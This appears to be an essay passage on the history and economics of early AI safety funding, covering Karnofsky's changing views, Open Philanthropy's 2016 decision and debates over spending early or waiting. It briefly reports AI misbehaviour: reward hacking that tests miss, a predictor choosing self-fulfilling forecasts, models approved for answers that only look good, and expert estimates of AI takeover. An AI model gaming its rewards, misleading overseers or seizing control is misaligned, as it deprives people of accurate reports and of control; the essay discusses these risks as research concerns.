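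80,000 Hours thinks that rising returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems. In 2014, for example, the last £20,000 a year would have determined whether CSER had a postdoc. A small donor could avoid this difficulty by giving to a group that already had staff. It is harder to avoid when building an academic field, since students need supervisors and researchers need colleagues who can review their papers. If returns do rise at first, large donors have a reason to give a lot at once, and small donors have a reason to pool their money.

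Future funding is a more serious problem for the argument. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out that an early gift adds to all the work done before a solution is needed, not just that year's work. Manifund's database now tracks $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003. On that base, an extra $1 million gives ln(1 + 1/2,800), or about 0.0004, nearly 1,300 times less than on the $1.75 million base. The final total will be larger still.

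Cotton-Barratt responded with a second model, in which work attracts more work. If a donor increases all the work done so far by 1% and the field keeps growing at the same rate, the total stays 1% higher from then on. Under this model, a donation should be compared only with the work already done, which in 2015 was very little. Cotton-Barratt thought both models were extreme and that the truth was probably somewhere between them. The range between them is enormous, and where a donor falls within it depends mainly on whether early money causes later growth.

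Early work could also be worth more per person, because later researchers build on it. A commenter made this point about the online calculator in *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, noting that "nine women cannot make a baby in a month". The calculator used the eventual size of the safety community. One of its makers agreed that it left something out, but guessed that the effect was less than a factor of ten.

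### Room for more funding and the shortage of people

Even a donor who accepted all these replies still needed somebody to give the money to. Estimates of how much the field could use varied enormously:

| What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| The strongest proposals to FLI in 2015 that Musk's money did not cover | $1.2 million |
| MIRI's most ambitious plan in 2015 | $6 million |
| Everything the field could use productively in 2016 | $10 million to $25 million |
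| Everything that applicants requested from FLI in 2015 | about $100 million |
| The "truly appropriate" level of funding | about $1 trillion |

The third and fifth estimates come from *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (Gaensbauer 2016), which gave the range for 2016 and reported the trillion as a figure Gaensbauer had heard from other people. Much of the variation comes from people answering different questions. The $1.2 million would pay for the best proposals that researchers had already written, while the $100 million includes hundreds of proposals that FLI rejected. A trillion dollars only makes sense as an answer to Cotton-Barratt's question about how much the world should spend in total. Gaensbauer thought it impractical to discuss such a sum when nobody had a plan for increasing spending from about $10 million a year to even $100 million.

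The range of $10 million to $25 million is the most useful of these for a donor, but it includes money the field already had. Subtracting Farquhar's $6.56 million for 2016 leaves room for about $3 million to $18 million more. Gaensbauer admitted that people outside the field could not reasonably estimate the figure, but thought FLI could easily have awarded more than twice as much in 2015. A commenter objected that Open Philanthropy would have given more if it had seen more grants worth making. The commenter had the better evidence, since Open Philanthropy's staff had read the proposals. But many winners had cut their budgets to very little and could have used larger grants.

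Some donors thought there was less room for more funding after Musk's gift. Gaensbauer quotes Topher Hallquist, who wrote about his 2015 donations that the gift had made such room "harder to find". Hallquist saw a strong case for waiting to see what the new money achieved.

People were often scarcer than money. Bostrom told The Register that the field needed highly talented people trained in mathematics and theoretical computer science, preferably ones who cared about humanity's long-term future. Karnofsky saw few grants ready to make in 2016 and considered Open Philanthropy's senior staff time scarcer than its funds. In his post on AI Impacts, Farquhar forecast spending of $10.5 million for 2017 but warned that slow hiring at the new research centres could reduce it.

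The shortage was not the same everywhere, however. FHI had once found four researchers it wanted but could afford only one. According to Gaensbauer, managers at both FHI and CSER were still saying in 2016 that their grants paid almost exclusively for research and left too little for operations. A private donor could help fund operations immediately, without having to find new researchers.

Money could also bring in new people, but more slowly. Bostrom suggested to Open Philanthropy that it might pay capable people to work on AI safety for two years, without telling them what to study, and then evaluate their progress. A funder willing to do this could give much more than one looking for finished proposals. For individuals, the choice between giving money and doing research was harder to reverse. A computer scientist who believed the field mainly lacked money might take a well-paid software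 job to donate, when the field needed another researcher more.

The shortage eased over the following decade. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people now work on AI alignment and control. Its scale treats the $10 million in Wiblin's profile as equivalent to about 100 people.

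## How GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project decided to fund the field

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk research in 2007 and made it a priority nine years later. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account for Open Philanthropy, he recalled accepting early on that very powerful AI was possible and would not necessarily share human values. He held back because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). He assumed that experts who ignored it had good reasons, even if he didn't know what they were. GiveWell's blog (2010) reported his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

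### Two conversations in 2011

In February 2011 Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views but doubted that they had the right team or approach. According to GiveWell's notes, he wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. He reasoned that if the staff had unique insights into AI, they should be able to build better translation or speech recognition programs along the way. They replied that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI might cause the danger they wanted to prevent. This was consistent with their beliefs, but it gave donors little way to judge how capable the team was.

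The staff also had no immediate plans for more money, which was reason enough not to recommend the institute to new donors. Both sides rejected some supporters' argument that even a minuscule chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. They called this argument "Pascal's Mugging", after an imaginary mugger who gets people's money by promising an enormous reward.

Karnofsky then spoke to Jaan Tallinn, whom the staff had named as one of their most impressive supporters. In the edited record of their call and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), they disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. Tallinn thought the chance of people dying in an AI disaster was at least 10%, and compared safety research to looking for a cure for one's own terminal illness. Karnofsky thought safety research was like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Dario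 Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted that the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" would turn out to describe AI at all, and suggested that attempts to prevent a disaster might cause one. Four years later, Amodei was one of GiveWell's two main advisers on the subject.

### The 2012 criticism

In May 2012, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on the forum LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. The institute hoped to develop a theory of how to give a superhuman AI goals compatible with human ones. He had three main objections to this plan.

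One of Karnofsky's objections was that nobody could safely rely on such a theory. He thought the chance of disaster would exceed 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer design. An agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation but only displays the result. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could work this way. A very intelligent tool could help people study how to build a safe agent, and they could run experiments before giving any system the power to act. He thought that by assuming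 advanced AI would be an agent, the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

Finally, Karnofsky found the institute's scenario too specific. He argued that narrower AI systems might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

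Taken literally, these estimates give the institute's plan less than a 1% chance of being both relevant and successful. Even that could be worth a million dollars a year if success meant preventing extinction. Much of the criticism therefore depended on the claim about tools, which implied that the institute might be increasing the risk.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. He thought its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with its main message. Its staff appeared to believe they were unusually rational but had no outstanding achievements to show for it, and they spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of theory. The theft in 2009 had cost the institute 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund until they found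 something better. But he considered the cause itself fairly promising and planned to investigate it.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, had read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and generally agreed with its complaints about the institute's past competence. In the comments, he recalled that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. By then the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly.

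Both men disputed the argument about tools. Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is a simple instruction in English but not in mathematics, and that a safe tool would need much the same research as a safe agent. One commenter pointed out that a program designed to predict accurately might favour self-fulfilling predictions. For example, it might choose to predict a bank's failure because announcing the prediction would cause a run on the bank. People might also be unable to check a tool's advice. If it recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, they would have to trust its description of what the sequence did.

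Muehlhauser added that even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this reply, and thought a team reckless enough to do so probably wouldn't slow down to use the institute's theory. But people can also turn tools into agents without being reckless. A systems administrator in the comments described writing programs that answered a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once their answers were reliable. The distinction between tools and agents is less reassuring if people have a reason to stop checking a tool once it works well.

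Karnofsky's advice to withhold money had no visible effect, since contributions to the institute rose by about half in 2012.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. He had expected experts to have strong arguments against the institute's concerns, but many seemed to him simply uninterested or afraid of appearing unserious. In January 2014 GiveWell began a short investigation. That month Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed existential risk. Karnofsky said he preferred to think about the wider category of global catastrophic risks and didn't see a very sharp distinction between the two.

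The interviews with Russell, Mitchell and Dietterich followed between February and April. According to GiveWell's summary, Russell said it was unclear how to write down a goal that would make an AI system weigh its options acceptably. Training the system with rewards might not avoid the problem, because someone still has to define when the system earns a reward. By June, Karnofsky suspected that researchers were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on, and he had no well-founded belief that it could wait.

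A few interviews could not settle this. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* persuaded Karnofsky more. He had skimmed the book before its release, thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss it. Instead, it received a lot of positive attention, and he didn't find the published criticisms compelling.

GiveWell considered the Edge.org discussion of the book representative of those criticisms. In his contribution, Russell wrote that nobody needed proof of the danger, only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". A critic therefore couldn't justify doing nothing just by showing that a catastrophe might never happen. GiveWell shared Russell's view that many of the critics had answered a weaker argument than Bostrom's. Karnofsky had suspected that his own argument about tools explained AI researchers' lack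 of interest, but he saw none of them using it.

Karnofsky's prediction about the book had failed, which was a good reason to change his mind. The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 then convinced him that experts were not keeping strong counterarguments to themselves. But people who think a subject is silly rarely write a careful refutation of it, and they are less likely to attend a conference about it. In 2012 he had taken the experts' silence as a sign that they had good objections, and by 2015 he took it as a sign that they hadn't looked at the subject. His conversations with researchers supported the new interpretation, but many of those conversations were private, so outsiders couldn't check them.

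Karnofsky now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Progress in machine learning had also weakened his argument about tools. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to earn rewards, an agent may be much easier to build than a tool. People also have great difficulty seeing how deep learning systems reach their results. Karnofsky had also come to think better of effective altruists. He had once considered AI risk their "strange preoccupation", according to Open Philanthropy's summary of his account.

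He still refused to bet on unusual ideas without investigating them thoroughly, and he still saw some potential in tools. He did not withdraw his criticism of the old Singularity Institute, but he thought MIRI had since fixed some of the problems he had described, particularly its lack of focus.

### The August 2015 report

Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes the 2015 report as a "shallow investigation" that a post from 2016 supersedes. The report's case for preparing against loss of control has roughly five steps:

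| Claim | Support | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to do most human jobs could arrive within decades | In surveys, many AI researchers gave this a substantial chance within 10 to 40 years | Confident forecasts are difficult or impossible |
| Intelligence above human level could bring great power | Humans came to dominate other species after evolution had had little time to improve on their ancestors' intelligence | Extra intelligence might bring only limited benefits |
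| A powerful system might have a harmful goal | Machine learning had progressed much further on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring values | The system might just set its own reward to the maximum |
| People might not correct it in time | AI abilities could change too quickly for trial and error | Narrower AI might change the situation first |
| Research could already help | GiveWell and its advisers found this intuitively plausible | Others might do the most important work later |

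The support for these claims was uneven. GiveWell had not vetted the researchers' forecasts, and its comparison with human evolution relied on impressions it had not documented. It also gave no probability for the whole argument. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. But given the stakes, GiveWell didn't need a high probability to justify funding. Even if the research did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, it might help with the problems of surveillance, autonomous weapons or unemployment.

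GiveWell worried that funding the field could lead governments to regulate AI too early. It thought nobody should campaign for regulation yet, because the risks and policy options were poorly understood. But it guessed that its support would make bad regulation less likely, because governments might regulate AI anyway and would probably do it better if someone had studied the options. Technical research seemed especially unlikely to cause regulation, since people might see less need for rules if computer scientists were already working on the problem.

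By 2016 Karnofsky was more worried about this. He thought that publicising the risks had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage, and that people paid to study misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract more attention to it. He expected regulation at that stage to slow down useful systems or drive research underground or abroad, and he thought the publicity had already made such regulation a real possibility. He was therefore interested in funding credible analysts who could judge whether rules were needed, even if they argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

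### The May 2016 decision

Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, worried in 2015 that the attention from Bostrom's book and Musk's gift meant the field was no longer neglected, just as he was becoming convinced of its importance. After supporting FLI's grant competition, the Open Philanthropy Project hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. The results reassured Karnofsky, and in May 2016 he announced that potential risks from advanced AI would be a major priority that year.

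He argued that the cause was important because of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years, and he was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. The possible harm seemed large enough to make the cause important even if there was a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive in that time. But he expected AI to be good for the world overall, and he thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely, partly because people would take precautions.

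He considered the cause highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists, and his doubts about its tractability had eased. He had once thought that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that earlier technical work would probably be irrelevant by then. A 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years weakened this argument, because the methods in use at the time might still be in use when it did. He had also learned of technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever transformative AI arrived. One was reward hacking, which tests might miss if a system became capable of it only later.

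The cases for importance and tractability therefore both depended largely on the same 20-year estimate, and would be weaker if transformative AI were a century away. Karnofsky said he would still have chosen the cause if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, but would not have given it such high priority. He also hoped to bring more technically trained people into the field, who might be useful later even if their first projects were not.

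At first the Open Philanthropy Project committed mainly senior staff time rather than money. Before the announcement, its staff asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers generally supported their plans. But most had not spent much time thinking about the risks, so the conversations were better evidence that researchers would cooperate than that the danger was real. A few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical also declined to talk.

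A year later, Dewey (2017) wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that the cause looked at least as promising as before. Few other funders had entered the field, and it had been easier than expected to interest AI researchers in the problems. Dewey was less confident about studying how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI, saying Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". Dewey ran the programme and so was not a neutral judge of its prospects, but admitting this uncertainty makes the favourable parts of the assessment easier to believe.

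### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Open Philanthropy published an essay by Karnofsky on "hits-based giving". He argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good that philanthropy does, so a funder should be willing to support projects that will probably fail. For example, he would have considered a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, and no effect otherwise, as good as one certain to prevent 500, because both prevent 500 deaths on average.

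His historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that a list of famous successes leaves out the failures, though he thought his examples came from a fairly small group of major philanthropists.

A funder who makes ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 35% chance that all of them fail. With 50 such grants, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But grants for AI risk are not independent. If the problem turns out to be easy, or if advanced AI is much further away than expected, many of them will achieve little for the same reason. Open Philanthropy also worked on unrelated causes, which partly protected it from this shared risk.

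Karnofsky did not require strong evidence or expert agreement to fund a project, because other funders had probably already taken on problems that had both. But he wanted the people choosing grants to understand the subject deeply, or to rely on someone they trusted who did. This approach makes a funder hard to evaluate, since ten failures in a row could be due to bad judgement or bad luck. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study of how often the approach succeeded.

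### The critics and the replies

Some people who followed GiveWell's advice preferred to keep giving to global health. In *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden’s advice*, one reader of the 2012 criticism wrote that their last donation had gone to a malaria charity GiveWell recommended. This reader thought the benefits of supporting the Singularity Institute were highly uncertain and much less clear than those of supporting an organisation with near-term results.

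Karnofsky accepted that disagreement among intelligent, well-meaning people was some reason to prefer GiveWell's top charities, which still had to meet its usual standards of evidence. He did not claim that AI risk research was a safer choice, but he thought a funder looking for very large successes had to set that reason aside.

The journalist Dylan Matthews raised related objections in Vox in August 2015, after attending an effective altruism conference at Google. He found it suspicious that a movement with so many computer scientists had decided that funding computer science was one of the best ways to help the world. He also objected that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of future lives could justify almost anything.

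Karnofsky had rejected that kind of argument since 2011, and a 10% chance of transformative AI is not tiny. This only partly answers the objection, because the 10% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that a grant prevents a disaster. Counting only people alive in 2016, a $1 million grant for AI research would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 15 million to do as much good as the grant in Karnofsky's example that prevents 500 deaths. The required reduction is small, but nobody could measure whether a grant had achieved it, so Karnofsky had to rely on his judgement of the people and the problems they were working on.

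The charge of self-interest is less convincing against Karnofsky. He and Amodei had started as sceptics, and he had publicly advised donors not to support MIRI. But by 2016 his advisers, grantees and staff belonged to a small circle. He admitted that this circle could be an "echo chamber", and that effective altruists and close technical advisers might have reinforced his belief in the cause too strongly.

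In his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky explained why he accepted this risk. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and he valued their opinions more than most people's. He thought that if he refused to take their advice or consider their projects, he might miss some of the few grants that would matter most. Instead, Open Philanthropy's staff were to tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

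These precautions were sensible, but they worked less well in a field where the funder believed that nobody outside the circle had comparable expertise. People inside such a circle can struggle to tell a good idea that others have overlooked from a bad one that appeals only to their friends. Karnofsky accepted that his approach carried a real risk of overconfidence. The conversations with 25 researchers were the most direct attempt to reduce this risk, but they were confidential, and few of the researchers had studied the question closely.

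GiveWell described its staff's ties to FLI's applicants in detail in 2015, but by August 2017 Open Philanthropy had stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with. Some of the ties later became more significant. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky about AI, it disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded, and that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest financial supporter.

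## The case for paying early and the case for waiting

Most people who worried about AI in 2015 did not expect it to become dangerous soon. In a 2014 essay on the timing of existential risk work, Toby Ord of FHI cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. For the leading AI researchers among them, the median was 2050. A donor could reasonably ask why they should fund research 25 to 35 years before anyone needed it.

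### Reasons to wait

Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate at FHI, argued for years in favor of waiting. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he pointed out that nobody yet knew how future AI systems would be structured, how they would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy them. One reason to wait was that "you'll know more later", and another was that people who save their resources have more to work with when the problem arrives.

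Ord favoured early action overall but accepted that it is hard to know in advance which work will matter, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may discover that AI was not the main danger, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

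Hanson also expected to have plenty of time. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), he described asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability. At that rate, a subfield would need 200 to 400 years to get all the way there, and a broadly capable system would take longer because it would need most of the subfields at once. He admitted his survey was small and informal.

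His other argument was about who should worry about AI risk. In a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared AI systems to firms and governments, which are already more powerful than any individual. Their owners have good reasons to keep control of them, and law, competition and social norms limit the damage when they fail. He saw one main exception, in which a single small project improves its AI so fast that within hours to months it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody could correct such a system afterwards, so early work on safe designs would make sense. Hanson thought this scenario very unlikely.

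Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, was blunter, comparing preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars in Splinter's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*. He said both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was more worried about jobs. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to others starting committees on the subject, as long as he didn't have to join one.

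Ng's comparison combines a claim about timing with a claim that there was nothing useful to do yet. The second claim was easier to dispute in 2015, because Russell, Dietterich and others had already proposed research that could start immediately. Ng was also talking about software becoming conscious or evil, which was not the danger Russell had described.

### Reasons to start

Ord replied that some kinds of work are worth more the earlier people do them. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting its course early prevents more wasted effort. The benefits of training, and of learning to run an organisation well, last longer if they start sooner. Early work can also attract more workers, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But he warned that very fast growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely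 to collapse.

By this reasoning, donors in 2015 should have paid mainly for people, institutions and better priorities, and left most direct research until later. Ord made exceptions for research that showed whether the risk was credible, gave the subject academic standing or kept supporters interested. FLI's competition fits this advice better than MIRI's theorems do.

Some research also has to happen in order, as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. Hiring a thousand researchers in the final year would therefore not make up for a decade of missed work. Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. In MIRI's proposal to FLI, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues gave a more ambitious example, pointing out that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had derived the equation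 for a rocket's motion in 1903, long before anyone reached space (Future of Life Institute). But Tsiolkovsky could use Newton's laws, whereas nobody yet knew which laws would describe advanced AI.

After Ord wrote the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt showed him a stronger reason for early direct research. If AI arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra piece of work will matter more. Only people working before 2030 can prepare for AI that arrives that year, while those working as late as 2050 can still prepare for AI that arrives in 2060.

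Cotton-Barratt turned this into a model. The value of a little extra work on a scenario is proportional to

(chance of the scenario × relevance of work done now) ÷ total work done before the deadline.

He used it to compare research aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with research aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and asked FHI researchers for estimates. By their median answers, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so research aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable.

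In his second model, where work attracts more work, research on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as research on early arrival. The inputs were also very uncertain, with only five to eight estimates of each. Combining the lowest estimates in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of research was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the field might be neglecting early arrival. He suspected that people avoided work on early arrival partly because it would probably look silly afterwards.

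### An example with two dates

Cotton-Barratt compared two kinds of research, but a donor also had to choose between spending and saving. Suppose that in 2015 a donor has $1 million and thinks there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives in 2030 and an 80% chance that it arrives in 2055. Others will fund $100 million of work by 2030 if AI arrives then, or $1 billion by 2055 if it arrives later. Research done in 2015 is 60% as useful as last-minute research if AI arrives in 2030, and 40% as useful if it arrives in 2055. If the donor saves the money, it doubles by 2055 but funds no research if AI arrives in 2030.

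With logarithmic returns, each 1% of extra useful work raises the chance of success by about the same amount. The donor's choices then look like this:

| | Extra useful work if AI arrives in 2030 | Extra useful work if AI arrives in 2055 | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $1 million in 2015 | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.152% |
| Save it and spend $2 million later | 0 | 0.2% | 0.160% |

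The numbers are invented, although the ratios between the two dates are close to the FHI medians. With these numbers, saving and spending are almost equally good. But saving is almost twice as good if the chance of early arrival is 10%, and spending is about one and a half times as good if it is 30%. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years would not have been enough to decide between them.

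The table's assumption that a donor who saves gets no warning matters more than the exact probability. If the donor could see in 2027 that AI was coming, and could find researchers ready to start, the saved $1 million would add 1% to the early total instead of 0.6%, and saving would be better for both dates. In his blog post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson described this as the normal pattern for technology, in which people mostly deal with problems as they appear.

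The table also leaves out growth. Suppose the $1 million spent in 2015 attracts another $2 million of work before 2055, but none before 2030. The average for spending then rises to 0.312%, about twice the figure for saving. Ord's guess of a hundred extra hours for each early hour would favor early spending by a much wider margin. The case for paying early therefore rested mostly on growth and on the possibility that AI would arrive without much warning.

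### How the forecasts turned out

Progress has been much faster than Hanson or Ng expected. Ng argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, since machines translated between English and Chinese far worse than people who had read a fraction as much text. In September 2016 Google switched its Chinese-to-English translation to a neural network, which greatly reduced the errors, and by 2026 language models could translate many texts about as well as professionals.

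Hanson's forecast about the economy was more accurate. In 2015 he bet $1,200, at 12–1 odds, that labour's share of American income would not fall below 40% by 2025. It was still above 50% in 2025, so he should have won. AI's abilities can evidently grow much faster than its effects on employment, so a bet on jobs was a poor test of how soon AI might become dangerous.

By November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had received $50,000 in FLI's competition, thought the danger was very close. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He was already worried in 2015, but if his forecasts are even roughly right, AI is arriving within the 20 years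 that Cotton-Barratt counted as "soon", and the donors who prepared for an early date made a better choice than the medians suggested.

The journalist Dylan Matthews criticised effective altruists' interest in AI in 2015 but now agrees with them. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he wrote that he had relied too much on the silence of mainstream institutions, which turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought. He was impressed by the careers of three people he had met at a conference in 2015: Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and more or less founded the study of how neural networks work internally; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of Anthropic's AI, Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research.

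Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so he is no longer an outside critic. His examples are also better evidence for taking AI seriously than for making the 2015 grants. Olah worked at Google, Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal, and Askell was a doctoral student in philosophy. None of them received an FLI grant, and Askell and Shlegeris moved to full-time AI safety work only later.

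### What became of the funded work

Christiano's project on human oversight had the clearest practical result. In 2017, after he had joined OpenAI, he and colleagues there and at DeepMind tested a related idea by showing people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asking which was better. One program learned to predict the answers, and the robot learned to do whatever that program scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

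Companies later applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models, including the one behind ChatGPT. The method did not solve the two problems in Christiano's 2015 proposal. The program can still predict people's judgements wrongly, and people can still approve of answers that look good but aren't, especially on subjects too complicated to check. Christiano went on to found the Alignment Research Center and lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Yet in Patel's interview he gave no current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope was that AI systems would find a solution themselves.

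Stuart Russell's work led to a research center more than to a standard method. In 2016 he started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from the Open Philanthropy Project. His theory of machines that remain uncertain about what people want gave researchers a precise way to study why a system might allow people to switch it off. But the large companies mostly trained their language models with human feedback and related methods, and did not base them on Russell's model of a cooperative game between a person and a machine.

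Owain Evans stayed in the field but moved on from inferring people's preferences. He now directs the nonprofit Truthful AI, is affiliated with Russell's centre and has, like Christiano, been chosen to give Toronto's Hinton Lectures, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*. In 2025 he and colleagues found that a language model they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Nobody could have planned that experiment in 2015, when no such models existed. Evans's career is a good example of Ord's argument that flexible resources are least affected by nearsightedness.

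Katja Grace's AI Impacts produced results that people could use sooner. It had asked FLI for money to compare computers with the brain and to look for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It eventually found ten cases in which a technology made, all at once, more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. This bears directly on Hanson's claim that sudden jumps are rare, although a jump in one measure, such as the power of explosives, is a much smaller change than one project overtaking the world. Grace also led a survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 and repeated it later. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

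MIRI solved one of its main problems from 2015, how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a single method to replace the two incompatible ones. It uses a simulated market where traders bet on whether such statements are true, at prices equal to the reasoner's probabilities. The method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It is far too slow to use in practice, but it was a real advance in the theory.

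MIRI became much more pessimistic about its own research. In 2020 it announced that a newer programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time, even though MIRI had started before almost anyone else. MIRI did not say its earlier theorems were wrong or worthless, but the doubts that Open Philanthropy's advisers had about its agenda in 2016 now look sound.

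### What the early money changed

Christiano has said that somebody would certainly have developed training from human feedback eventually. Other researchers had already tried simpler versions, and OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the 2017 experiments. FLI's $50,000 may have helped him think about human oversight for a year or so before he joined OpenAI, but at most it brought the method forward a little.

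An earlier start helps only if researchers can also take the next step earlier, and on this point Christiano partly agrees with the case for waiting. He had hoped to move on quickly to methods in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers. Most of this work did not succeed until models were much larger, and he later admitted he had underestimated the necessary size by about a factor of 100. He considers this the best argument against the value of his early work, since people could have waited for the larger models. He also expects most effective safety research to happen on systems much closer to being dangerous.

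The method may also have done harm by making AI products more attractive. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by $10 billion, and attributed most of the chatbot's success to human feedback. Christiano replied that a convenient free chat interface mattered more, and guessed that his own work up to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by only a few days.

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj raised the broader possibility that correct early warnings made the situation worse. The history of the AI companies provides some evidence for this. Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel through MIRI's conference, and OpenAI's founders cited safety as a reason to compete with Google. If early concern about AI shortened the time available, some of the best later safety research may only have made up for the damage.

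MIRI's work, by contrast, depended on donors who worried about AI, so its results are among the clearest effects of early money, but they are also among the hardest to connect to the AI systems that companies built. Grace's surveys probably come closest to being both useful and dependent on early funding, because academic funders had shown little interest in funding repeated surveys that asked researchers when AI would overtake people. But AI Impacts already had support from MIRI's donors, and FLI's grant was only part of its income.

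The growth that Ord hoped for is even harder to measure, because progress in AI brought people and money into safety research after 2015, as did the early institutes, books and grants. A grant at the right moment may have contributed a lot to a successful career such as Evans's, or FLI's reviewers may have recognised someone who would have succeeded anyway. Comparing the winners with applicants just below the funding cutoff would help, but Open Philanthropy's money funded many of them too.

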